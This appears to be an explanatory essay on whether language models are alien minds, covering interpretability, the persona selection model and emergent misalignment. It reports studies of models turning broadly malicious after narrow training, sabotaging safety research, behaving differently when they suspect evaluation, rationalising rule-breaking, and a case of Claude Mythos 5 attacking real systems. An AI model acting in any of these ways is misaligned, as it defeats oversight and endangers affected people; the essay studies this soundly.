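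The analogy also leaves out what researchers can do to a language model. They can copy it, rerun it from the same weights with one word of the question changed, and compare the answers. They could not restart a first meeting with an alien visitor in this way. Researchers can also alter the model's internal state while it works. In activation patching, they run a model on "The capital of France is" and save its internal activity. They then run it on "The capital of Germany is", but replace the activity of one component with the saved activity from the French run. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Berlin", that component helped to carry the information about which country was in the question. By repeating this for other components, they can trace how that information moves through the network.

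Rerunning a model is a limited way to study it because models can sometimes recognise a test. One study that Pierucci and colleagues cite found that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use better than chance, though not as well as people could. In another, models took fewer covert actions when they mentioned in their reasoning that they might be under evaluation. Repeating an encounter many times may therefore show an investigator only how the model behaves when the encounter looks like a test.

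### Distinctions without names

Pierucci and colleagues take the strongest meaning of "alien" and try to give it a formal basis. They let M stand for all the distinctions that a model represents and uses, and H for those that people can adequately relate to concepts of their own. The remainder is X:

X = M \ H

Researchers have found internal patterns that correspond to place, sentiment and the refusal of a request, so all three belong to H. The definition allows X to be empty, so it doesn't require any xeno-representations to exist.

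Their counting argument concerns how many distinctions a network could draw. Suppose it has only four internal states. A distinction separates the states that have some property from those that lack it. Each state can fall on either side, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible distinctions, including the two that put all four states on the same side. In general, N states allow 2ᴺ distinctions.

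With so few states, people can describe every group of them. For example, if the four states occur when the model reads "Paris", "Rome", "apple" and "pear", the first two are the states for cities. Even pairs that look arbitrary can share a property, as "Paris" and "pear" both begin with P, and "Paris" and "apple" both have five letters. If people find no shared property, they can describe a group by listing its members.

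Lists soon become useless as the number of states grows. A thousand states allow about 10³⁰¹ distinctions. An alphabet of 30 characters yields only about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷ strings of up to 100 characters, so even if every string named a different distinction, practically all distinctions would have no name of that length. Real networks have vastly more than a thousand possible states. Pierucci and colleagues also give a version for a network with infinitely many states. Finite descriptions can be numbered one, two, three and so on, but Georg Cantor proved that the subsets of an infinite set cannot, so some subsets have no finite description. Actual computers store numbers to limited precision and so have finitely many states, which means only the finite version applies to them directly.

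The argument proves that distinctions without short names are possible, but not that a model uses any of them. It applies equally to a thousand numbered stones, which can be sorted into two heaps in about 10³⁰¹ ways but represent nothing. Human brains also have far more possible states than there are short descriptions, so the argument does not distinguish language models from people either. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most possible distinctions are arbitrary. They count something as a representation only if it reliably tracks some regularity and takes part in the model's computation, and they treat the existence of xeno-representations as an empirical question.

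People can also have a concept without having a short description of it. Most people can recognise a friend's walk without being able to describe it. Pierucci and colleagues mention that Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, and they agree that having a word for something differs from being able to represent it. Counting descriptions is therefore weak evidence of what people could learn to recognise with practice.

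The proposed examples of xeno-representations are hypothetical. One is a feature that makes words far apart in a text more likely to share a letter, which would be odd but easy to state. Another is the point halfway between a model's patterns for "love" and for Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Both patterns are lists of numbers, so the halfway point exists, but no human concept corresponds to it. It is interesting only if it affects the model consistently, for example if the output changes in the same way whenever an experimenter pushes the model's activity to that point.

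Pierucci and colleagues would look for xeno-representations among internal patterns that researchers can locate repeatedly, that change the model's behaviour when altered, and that available interpretability methods cannot explain in a stable way. A pattern can meet the last condition merely because nobody has thought of the explanation yet. For example, someone who studied the pair "Paris" and "apple" before noticing that both words have five letters would have had a candidate. Pierucci and colleagues accept that any candidate might later turn out to have an ordinary interpretation, so identifying a xeno-representation is always provisional.

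Millière and Buckner explain that, on mainstream philosophical theories, a pattern of activity represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, influences behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and can misrepresent the feature. This standard makes the search harder, because it is hard to say that a pattern misrepresents something without knowing what it is about. Researchers who cannot name the feature might still partly meet this standard by showing that the pattern normally appears with a certain group of inputs, sometimes appears without them, and leads the model into errors when it does.

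### What researchers have found inside

Most of what researchers have found in language models so far looks familiar. Andy Arditi and colleagues identified a direction in models' internal activity that goes with refusing requests. Removing it made models refuse much less, and adding it made them refuse more. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that models arrange the days of the week in a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and use this circle to help work out which day comes a certain number of days after another.

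Pierucci and colleagues warn that these results come from a biased sample. Researchers generally start from a human idea, such as refusal, collect examples with and without it, and look for a pattern that separates the two. This method can find only ideas that people have already named. Xeno-representations might therefore go unnoticed if they exist, but the bias is not evidence that they do.

Some of the matches may also be weaker than they look. Researchers often train a second, smaller program, called a probe, to detect some property from a network's activity. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond and working out the word from the ripples. A probe can likewise recover information that the network itself doesn't use. Pierucci and colleagues cite a related result about sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into features that people can try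 to label. In experiments on artificial languages, Abhinav Menon and colleagues found features that matched a recognizable property of the input but had little effect on what the network did next.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) shows how familiar concepts can combine into an unfamiliar procedure. The paper traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One route through the network estimated the size of the answer, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together the two routes produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens.

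This result partly supports both sides. The procedure differs from the one schools teach, and the model's explanation apparently came from human accounts of addition. But a person can follow each step, and people also estimate sums and check last digits. The study therefore shows an unusual method made from ordinary parts, without any xeno-representation. It also gives a strong reason to be cautious about a model's fluent descriptions of itself, since neither the explanation nor the correct answer shows how the model did the sum.

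Anthropic met the same problem outside the laboratory. In 2026 it investigated cases in which Claude models had reached real computer systems after being told in their instructions that they were in a simulation. In its written reasoning, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, even as evidence to the contrary accumulated. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not reliably stop the attacks. According to Pierucci and colleagues, Anthropic cautioned against inferring what the model believed from what it wrote, and found weak evidence that the written statements were sometimes more confident than the internal state. Pierucci and colleagues add that the case is not evidence of a xeno-representation.

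Researchers can also ask whether separately trained networks develop the same internal organisation. They cannot compare the raw numbers, because each network has its own coordinates, but they can compare which things each network places close together. For example, a network trained on photographs and one trained on text partly agree if both place wolves near dogs and far from chairs. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks approach a shared statistical picture of reality as they become more capable, even when they learn from different kinds of data.

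Fabian Gröger and colleagues challenged the strongest form of this claim. They corrected the similarity measures for network size, because larger networks can score higher without being more alike. After the correction, the evidence that networks share the same overall arrangement was much weaker, but they still tended to place the same items near each other. In the example above, two networks might both put wolves next to dogs but differ in where they place animals as a group relative to furniture.

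If the structure of the world makes networks alike, it might make them like us too, because people learn from the same world. Pierucci and colleagues mention a related hypothesis, that features shared across networks are especially likely to match human brain responses. They also point out that agreement between networks does not guarantee such a match, because two networks could converge on a distinction that no person draws. Gröger's result leaves more room for differences between networks than Huh's did, but these need not be deep differences from people, since the same content can be arranged in different ways.

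In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues studied the narrower question of how much of a model's internal activity it can put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds patterns of activity that raise the probability of particular words later in the output. They call the set of these patterns J-space and compare it to a global workspace, a term from brain science for information that many processes can use at once. J-space is only a specific part of the model's activity, and much of the rest is not positioned to influence what the model reports.

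That remainder is the obvious place to look for xeno-representations, but much of it may be routine. People can't report how they keep their balance either, though balance is a familiar concept. A related method, natural language autoencoders, turns a pattern of activity into an English description and then reconstructs the pattern from the description alone. The accuracy of the reconstruction measures how much information the description preserved. A poor reconstruction might mean that English has no words for what the pattern represents, or only that the description was bad.

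Mistakes are less direct evidence of how a model works. Mitchell's later essay in The Yale Review, *Jagged Intelligence*, describes a problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five are a bit small. The small kiwis still count, so the answer is 190, but researchers at Apple found that irrelevant details like this made several models perform much worse. Mitchell concludes from such inconsistency that whatever internal models the systems have are "not like ours". The errors suggest some difference, but people fall for irrelevant details too, and we can't tell from a mistake alone which internal process caused it. Tracing the computation through the network, as Anthropic did for addition, would be better evidence.

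### Objections to calling the models alien

Millière and Buckner note that common tests of language models target abilities, such as "understanding" and "reasoning", that are often abstract and only implicitly defined. Much of the popular talk of alien intelligence has the same problem. A writer can start with a model's unusual training and end with its supposedly unknowable thoughts without saying that the subject has changed. A defender could point out that recent authors have defined their terms. Artiles and colleagues give a formula, and Pierucci and colleagues say what they would accept as a candidate.

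The reply answers the charge of vagueness, but the word "alien" adds little to the definitions. Artiles and colleagues could write "unlikely to occur to current researchers" instead. Because the definitions are separate, evidence for one meaning does not support another. Pachocki's case for an unfamiliar origin is strong, because developers know how they train the models, but it does not make an untranslatable concept any more likely to turn up. The word might still be worth keeping if it stops the public from assuming a human speaker, but it might mainly frighten them.

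Mitchell's objection applies even to a well-defined alien. In her later essay, she argues that metaphors influence what scientists study and how courts and governments treat a technology. People who think of a language model as an individual mind find it natural to give it an IQ test or a personality questionnaire. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has defended training on copyrighted books by comparing it to a person reading textbooks, an argument that would make no sense if the model were thought of as a library. Describing the model as an alien rather than a person still assumes that it is an individual with a mind, and Mitchell thinks that assumption needs an argument.

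A defender of the alien comparison might answer that it at least discourages the habits Mitchell complains about, since nobody would expect an IQ test written for schoolchildren to work on a visitor from another planet. Mitchell herself notes that cognitive scientists call babies and animals "alien intelligences", and that those who study them spend years learning to design control experiments. She would like AI researchers to adopt the same discipline. Used this way, "alien" means that researchers should check whether a subject solves a problem the way they assume, which is equally useful advice if the subject has no mind.

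Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023) makes a similar distinction. It values metaphors as "intuition pumps" but distrusts any claim that AI is certain to cause something because it is just like something else. The first-contact analogy can prompt a researcher to rerun a test with the details changed, and the rerun then provides its own evidence. But the analogy is not evidence that models will be hostile, wise, or impossible to understand, since those expectations come from stories about aliens nobody has met.

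## The model as a player of characters

Mitchell objected that the word "alien" still treats a language model as one individual with a mind. Under another account, which does not assume this, a model can produce many characters, and a chatbot user talks to one of them. Researchers call such a character a persona, and they call the one users normally meet the Assistant. A question about what the AI is like may then refer to the Assistant or to the network that produces it, and the answers can differ.

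### From simulators to role play

The terms "simulator" and "simulacra" come from "Simulators", an essay that the pseudonymous writer janus posted in September 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023), published in *Nature*, developed the idea for an academic audience. It defines the simulator as the base model together with the procedure that picks each token and the interface around it. In this account, the characters, or simulacra, exist only while the simulator runs, and the simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own, though a character can appear to have both.

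A company can create a rudimentary assistant with text alone, by starting the conversation with a hidden passage that describes a helpful AI and gives some sample exchanges. The model then continues the document in a way that fits. The user's messages become part of the same document, so they can change the character. In February 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot reported that it had threatened them or declared its love. Shanahan and colleagues trace this behaviour to plots in the training text. In their account, the model plays the rejected lover when a conversation starts to resemble a love triangle, and the rogue machine of science fiction when somebody threatens an AI.

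A language model plays a character more like an improviser than like an actor playing Hamlet, who has read the play and settled on a character beforehand. Shanahan and colleagues show this with the game of 20 questions, in which the user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. When the user gives up, the chatbot names something that fits all its earlier answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits equally well, which could not happen if it had fixed on one at the start. In the same way, the model keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and each new line narrows the range. The test works only on a model that writes nothing down in private, because today's reasoning models could record an object in their hidden reasoning and stick to it.

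The role-play view also distinguishes three reasons why a chatbot might state something false, each with its own test. If the chatbot is making things up, its answers will vary widely when the user regenerates them. If it is playing an honest character but its information is out of date, it will repeat the same wrong answer. For example, a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup will keep naming France as champions. If it is playing a deceiver, its answers will depend on what the listener knows. A dishonest car dealer lies about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. An investigator can expose the lie by playing both buyers.

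Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models. They thought reinforcement learning might break down the distinction between the simulator and its characters. They also warned readers not to take much comfort from the idea of role play, because a user who sends money to a swindler has lost it even if the model was only playing the swindler.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist returned to the subject in 2025 with an essay called "the void". *LLMs roleplay characters*, an introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends both that essay and "Simulators" as background to the persona selection model, which is the most developed version of the idea so far.

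### How the persona selection model works

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, researchers at Claude's developer Anthropic, published the theory in *The Persona Selection Model* in February 2026. They say the idea is not original to them, but they give it a name, state it more exactly and survey the evidence.

To continue a text well, a base model has to keep track of what the people in it want and believe, as in the story of Anna's keys. By predicting a vast range of documents during pretraining, the model learns to simulate real people, fictional characters, and both real and imaginary AI systems.

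Post-training selects and refines the Assistant from this range. *The persona selection model*, the version of the essay posted on LessWrong, describes the process in terms of probability. After pretraining, the model has a distribution over possible characters for the Assistant, including helpful, rude and manipulative ones. Each training example pairs an input with an output, and training on it makes characters who would have given that output more probable and other characters less so. The result is still a distribution, which the conversation narrows further. On this account, predicting what a chatbot will do means asking what the Assistant would do.

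This is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × P(example | malicious) / P(example | not malicious)

Suppose the Assistant has a 1 per cent chance of being malicious, or odds of 1 to 99, and that a malicious character is 50 times as likely as any other to write a certain piece of harmful code. One example of such code raises the odds to 50 to 99, a probability of about 34 per cent. A second independent example multiplies the odds by 50 again, to 2,500 to 99, or about 96 per cent. If the second example is nearly a copy of the first, it adds little, because anyone who wrote the first would probably have written the second.

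The same rule explains why the user's request matters. If the user asks for the harmful code, perhaps to teach a class about security, a helpful character will write it as readily as a malicious one. The ratio is then about 1, so the probability of malice stays at 1 per cent however many examples the model sees.

Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant explains everything a chatbot does, or that it is one consistent character. They accept that post-training can teach new skills, such as the format for calling a software tool, and that a model sometimes drops the character or plays it badly. These qualifications are reasonable, but they also make the theory harder to disprove.

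### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence is "emergent misalignment", a 2025 finding by Jan Betley and colleagues that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated ways. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including what it would do as ruler of the world. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but had an educational purpose.

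The effect also occurs outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They trained separate copies of GPT-4o on correct answers, obviously wrong answers and subtly wrong ones. Unlike the correct answers, both kinds of wrong answer made the model broadly malicious, and the subtly wrong ones had a slightly stronger effect. One copy trained on bad advice about cars suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

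The models in earlier studies might simply have been imitating a bad example, because the wrong answers they were trained on came from another model instructed to give them. Wang and colleagues therefore also used reinforcement learning, which gives the model only a score. Rewarding o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for wrong answers also made it broadly malicious. Because a score carries far less information than a written answer, they suggest that the training drew on a representation of malice the model already had. In some of its written reasoning, the retrained model described itself as having a "bad boy" persona.

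In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on four models with publicly available weights. They trained each on about 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, then asked it eight open-ended questions 30 times each. Between 17 and 35 per cent of the answers were misaligned, depending on the model and the subject. Models trained on good answers in the same fields gave at most one misaligned answer in 240.

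The title of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests another explanation, that narrow training erodes a model's safety training. Wang and colleagues found evidence that this isn't the whole explanation, using a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It initially scored 7 per cent for misalignment, all in a few narrow areas, but training on bad advice made it about as broadly malicious as it made the ordinary version. This model had little safety training to erode, but it had learned to be helpful, and the further training could have damaged that.

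The results also show that real training does not follow Bayes' rule exactly. The rule predicts the direction of a change in the model better than its size. With a ratio of 50 for each example, 6,000 independent examples would make malice practically certain, yet most answers from the models that Vetter and colleagues retrained were not misaligned. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples completely removed the misalignment caused by insecure code. In a strict Bayesian calculation, the order of the evidence does not matter, and 200 examples would hardly outweigh 6,000. Marks and colleagues themselves think the claim that further training amounts to Bayesian updating is somewhat too strong.

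Models also differ in how far they generalise from cheating. Anthropic's short summary, *The persona selection model*, reports that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. Explicitly asking for the cheating during training, a technique called inoculation prompting, prevented this. Anthropic compares the difference to that between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play. Wang and colleagues found a milder effect when they trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks. It became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

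### Finding the characters inside the network

If post-training selects from characters the model has already learned, researchers should find traces of those characters inside it. Wang and colleagues looked for these traces among the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in GPT-4o. They compared each feature's activity before and after the bad training and took the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most. They then artificially strengthened each one, which researchers call steering, and kept the ten that affected misalignment most.

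The most powerful was a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original model malicious, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. In documents like those used for pretraining, it activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Its activity sometimes rose before the researchers' ordinary tests detected any misalignment, so monitoring it could give early warning.

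Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four models. Bad training strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), and weakened those for refusal and for identity as an assistant. Strengthening one feature in Google's Gemma 3 made up to 62 per cent of the model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 per cent after retraining. Strengthening randomly chosen features almost never caused misalignment. However, the team selected about 30 candidate features per model by reading the features' labels, and only a fifth of these caused misalignment. Most of the features that changed in training had no obvious connection to character.

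Other researchers start from a description of a trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains how they extract a "persona vector":

persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

Adding a character trait's vector to a model's activity strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues made such vectors for evil, sycophancy and the tendency to invent facts. Prompt instructions and further training both shifted the model's activity along these vectors, which suggests that the two change the character in a similar way. Christina Lu and colleagues found an "Assistant Axis", a direction in the model's activity with the Assistant at one end, near helpful human professionals. Pushing a model toward the other end makes it lose track of being an AI assistant. The axis already exists in base models,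 where it seems to represent similar human characters.

These findings are the strongest support for the theory, because altering the features changes what the model does. They show that models reuse representations of human traits, but a trait is only part of a character, and many different characters can be sarcastic. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), a philosophical paper, adds that finding what controls sycophancy does not show where a single AI mind begins and ends. Marks and colleagues also acknowledge that reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would overestimate how common reused features are.

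Vetter and colleagues' final experiment is harder to interpret. They searched a million web documents for the ones that most strongly activated the features behind misalignment, and found recurring stories of villains and domination. Training models on these human-written documents did not reliably make them misaligned, but training on the same content did once another model had turned it into pairs of instructions and responses.

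A supporter of the persona selection model could say that a story about a villain is evidence about the villain, while a harmful answer in the Assistant's place is evidence about the Assistant. That explanation fits, but the new text also differed in its phrasing, which was a language model's. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train one model on harmful answers that people wrote in the Assistant's place and another on machine-written stories about villains.

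### Human habits and inhuman mistakes

Chatbots sometimes behave as if they were human without being trained to. Asked why people crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, promised to deliver products in person and described the blazer and tie it was wearing. OpenAI's o3 has claimed to have run code on its own MacBook. Marks and colleagues attribute these claims to the many human characters in the training text.

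Claude Opus 4 gave a similar result with a fictional machine. The researchers wrote the start of the model's private reasoning, up to the words "my secret goal of", and the model continued with making paperclips. Making paperclips is a stock goal in stories about AI taking over the world, and it is hard to see how Anthropic's training would have rewarded it. The result does not show that the model had a secret goal, since the researchers had already written that there was one.

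Some mistakes look less human. Models have written that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 once calculated that 3 + 5 = 8, called this incorrect, and then called it correct. Marks and colleagues compare such mistakes to a story in which a character says water boils at 50°C. The author may have made the error on purpose or may not know the right temperature. Either way, the author is still trying to write the character. The sentence would count against their theory only if the author wrote it for some other purpose, such as passing a coded message to readers.

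Comparing the model to an author is sensible, since an author cannot write a character who knows things the author does not. But the comparison makes the theory hard to refute by pointing to the model's mistakes, because humanlike behaviour counts as evidence for the persona, while inhuman behaviour can be explained as the model playing the persona badly. To test the theory with errors, researchers would have to say beforehand which errors come from a lack of ability, perhaps by checking whether the same model makes them when it writes as other characters.

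### Predictions and later explanations

The persona selection model appeared a year after emergent misalignment was reported, so it explained a result that was already known. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *The persona selection model* argued that it could have explained the opposite result just as well. Most people who write insecure code are careless or poorly trained, and very few are malicious. If the retrained models had stayed harmless, supporters could have said that the training had selected an incompetent but decent programmer.

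Marks replied that the training examples did not look like ordinary carelessness. The model had to fill in a few missing lines of a program, and those lines always contained a vulnerability. He estimated that about a sixth of the examples involved a command that gives everyone full access to a file, although nobody had asked for it. He also said the theory only requires malice to become more common, and that even the retrained models are seldom broadly malicious.

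Bayes' rule shows why both of them have a point. Suppose the Assistant has a 1 per cent chance of being malicious, a 20 per cent chance of being careless and a 79 per cent chance of being competent and honest. Suppose also that a malicious character writes a given flaw 50 per cent of the time, a careless one 20 per cent and a competent, honest one 1 per cent. After one example of the flaw, the probability of malice rises from 1 to about 9 per cent, but the probability of carelessness rises to 76 per cent. If the flaw is so blatant that a careless character writes it only 5 per cent of the time, the probability of malice rises to 22 per cent. The theory predicts that malice becomes more likely in both cases, but a useful forecast needs the starting probabilities, and nobody had measured those beforehand.

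Another experiment by Betley and colleagues is harder to explain both ways, as the commenter agreed. After they trained a model to use old-fashioned names for birds, it began answering other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. For example, it said that the United States had 38 states. The old bird names are much more common in nineteenth-century writing than in modern writing. Inoculation prompting also fits the theory closely, because it changes what the examples imply about the character while barely changing the examples themselves.

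Marks said that emergent misalignment had helped persuade him of the theory, which is a good reason to believe he didn't select the result to fit it. It also means that the result cannot serve as an independent test. Marks and colleagues do make some predictions that others could check. They expect, for example, that if a company wants a chatbot to keep its hidden instructions private, training it to say it does not know them will make it more willing to lie elsewhere, while training it to say it cannot reveal them will not. Researchers could publish how large a difference they expect and then run this comparison.

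### What lies behind the character

Saying that users talk to the Assistant leaves open what produces it. One answer is the shoggoth, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction. On this view, the network plays the Assistant only because doing so serves its own goals, so it might one day stop. At the other extreme, the network is like a computer's operating system. It runs the simulation that the characters are in but has no goals, and all goal-directed behavior comes from the characters.

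Marks and colleagues describe several views between or alongside these. The table lists the main ones with a result that would favour each.

| View | What lies behind the Assistant | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Shoggoth | An agent with inhuman goals | The same strange goal appears whichever character the model plays |
| Router | A simple mechanism that chooses between characters | The choice of character serves an aim that none of the characters has |
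| Operating system | A simulation engine without goals | Goals change completely when the character changes |
| Actor | Another human-like character who plays the Assistant | The Assistant's actions serve a second set of human-like goals |
| Narrative | A story with the Assistant in it | The Assistant changes when the plot calls for it, without having planned to |

The router, which switches between characters, is the least familiar idea. Suppose a model can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Both would mislead the user, but Bob would be telling the truth, so a search for dishonest characters would find nothing in the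 second case. A LessWrong commenter suggested training a detector on ordinary lies by the Assistant and then checking whether it also catches this kind of switching.

Marks and colleagues looked at what models write when they are not playing the Assistant. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file, as a base model might have done. This counts somewhat against the shoggoth analogy, since we might expect an agent with its own goals to show them outside conversations too.

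In another test, the researchers wrote a user's message that promised one of two tasks depending on a coin toss, and stopped just before the result. Heads meant working out the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program for poisoning a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 variations, it generally favoured the task the Assistant preferred, while its base model mostly stayed near even odds.

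Text prediction alone would not explain why the model favoured one side of a coin, so post-training had changed more than the Assistant's own lines. The network itself may have acquired the preference (the shoggoth view), the model may now write stories that go well for the Assistant (the narrative view), or the Assistant's traits may have spread to other characters (the operating-system view). Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by asking the model to write characters who prefer the opposite task and checking whether the coin then tends to land in those characters' favour.

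### Hard training and the selected character

Pachocki accepts that developers can focus a model on a well-behaved part of its pretraining data, but he objects that the good behavior may not survive further training. If developers train a well-behaved model hard enough on very difficult tasks, it can learn to keep thoughts that sound good while bending them to reach the goal. He thinks this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model. He does not name the model, but Claude Mythos 5's insistence that it was in a simulation would fit his description.

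The reinforcement learning formula from the flattery example shows how this could happen. Suppose the Assistant makes excuses for breaking a rule in 1 per cent of its attempts at a task, and those attempts receive 0.5 more reward because they succeed more often. If β, the weight on staying close to the starting model, is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of an excuse by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148. The Assistant then makes excuses in 60 per cent of its attempts.

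The calculation has the same form as the Bayesian one, but in reinforcement learning the multiplier depends on what earns the reward, rather than on who would behave in this way, as in the persona selection model. The reward may favour a combination of traits that no person in the training text had. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* adds that a model trained to superintelligence would have to extrapolate Claude's character, because there has never been a real superintelligent Claude for any text to describe.

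Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training will give a model more chances to acquire goals that don't belong to any character. How much a model can learn during post-training is unclear. In one study they cite, models struggled to learn unfamiliar codes, which suggests that post-training mostly draws out existing abilities. In another, small models learned to solve hard chess puzzles, apparently from scratch. Marks and colleagues also argue that a model will tend to adapt its existing characters, much as evolution adapted one set of forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers.

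This comparison is compatible with Pachocki's objection, because a flipper no longer works like an arm. In the LessWrong discussion, Marks considered whether something descended from the Assistant might survive heavy training without resembling any character from pretraining. If so, human psychology would gradually become less useful for predicting its behavior. Marks and colleagues wrote that they had not noticed this happening in 2025, although post-training grew substantially that year, but they had not measured it. A better test would follow one model through training on increasingly hard tasks and compare its reasoning with its actions at each stage.

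### What the character takes itself to be

A human character normally has one body and one life, but an AI character could identify with any of several things. Shanahan and colleagues asked in 2023 what a chatbot playing a character afraid of death would try to preserve. It might try to protect the computers it runs on, all the conversations under way, or only the conversation with the current user.

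Raymond Douglas, Jan Kulveit and colleagues took up this question in *The Artificial Self: Characterising the Landscape of AI Identity* (March 2026). According to *This Is So Claude!*, they distinguish six ways of defining an AI's self: its weights, one running instance, all instances together, successive models, the character, and the whole system around the model, including its tools and memory. *Literature Review*, an independent review of the paper, reports that changing which of these a model identified with could affect its harmful behaviour as much as changing its stated goals. People's expectations also influenced what the models reported about their internal states.

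If these results hold up, a developer needs to know what the Assistant identifies with, as well as whether it is kind or honest. A loyal character that identifies with one conversation might resist the end of that conversation, while an equally loyal one that identifies with the line of models might accept being replaced. Human psychology offers little guidance because people have never had to choose between such selves.

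### The character and the ghost

Marks and colleagues recommend reasoning about the Assistant as if it were a person, whereas Karpathy warns people not to think of language models as animals. The first piece of advice is mostly about a character, and the second is mostly about the network that produces it. Marks and colleagues agree that attributing beliefs and goals to the network itself is risky. They compare the Assistant to a character in a story, and readers can discuss what Hamlet wants without supposing that the paper and ink want anything. Karpathy calls his ghost a "shape shifter", so he also expects it to produce convincing human characters.

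Someone predicting whether a chatbot will apologise, take offence or refuse a request can start by asking what a person with the Assistant's traits would do. Human psychology is less useful for predicting whether it will miscount letters, forget yesterday's conversation or write a whole program without getting tired, because these depend on the network, its training and the software around it. One LessWrong commenter, thinking mainly of how the systems work, bet that a language model trained on an alien civilisation's writing would have more in common with our language models than ours have with people. Another, thinking mainly of what the systems can imitate, replied that such a model would contain no information about human moral judgements, which ours can predict because they were trained on human text.

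The distinction still leaves some disagreements, such as whether yelling at a model makes a difference. Karpathy expects that it doesn't, but it might well affect a human-like Assistant. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. The panic belongs to the character, but the same network produces the character's feelings and its work, so a change in one can affect the other.

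## Accounts that find no new mind

The persona account leaves open whether anything with a mind lies behind the Assistant. Some researchers think people should stop looking for a mind there. They group language models with libraries, printing presses and markets, and think it is a mistake to call them a new intelligence, whether ghost or alien. They accept that the technology is new and may change society a great deal.

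*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest version, published in *Science* by a political scientist, a psychologist, a statistician and a sociologist. They argue that large models are a new way for people to use information that other people have gathered. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi extended the argument in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), where they call it a "category error" to treat the models as self-motivated agents in the making.

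### Libraries, markets and bureaucracies

A cultural technology is a tool for storing, reorganising and passing on what people have produced. Writing lets people learn from someone who is far away or dead, print makes copies cheap, and a catalogue or search engine helps readers find the text they need. Social technologies such as markets, bureaucracies and elections coordinate large numbers of people, partly by summarising what they know or want.

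A market price is an example of such a summary forming without an author. When a harvest fails, some traders buy grain early and others hold back their stock, so the price rises. A baker in another country then buys less flour without hearing about the harvest. The price combines information from thousands of people, though none of them worked it out, and the market has no beliefs about grain. Farrell and colleagues take this point from the economist Friedrich Hayek.

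These summaries are lossy, meaning that nobody can recover the original details from them. Farrell and Shalizi give the example of nineteenth-century Chicago, where traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Suppose the top grade required 90 per cent sound grain. The owner of a grain elevator could buy one load that was 98 per cent sound and two cheaper loads that were 86 per cent sound, mix them to get exactly 90 per cent, and sell all three as top grade. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how, because the grades left out the information they needed.

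Farrell and colleagues see a language model as a lossy summary of text that lets users do things that were impractical with the text itself, such as turning a plain argument into flowery metaphors. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants, millions of other letter writers and the workers who rated the model's answers. Researchers can sometimes trace an output back to particular texts. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues published a method for estimating which training texts most influenced an output, and *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2026) identifies one of the texts they found as Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*.

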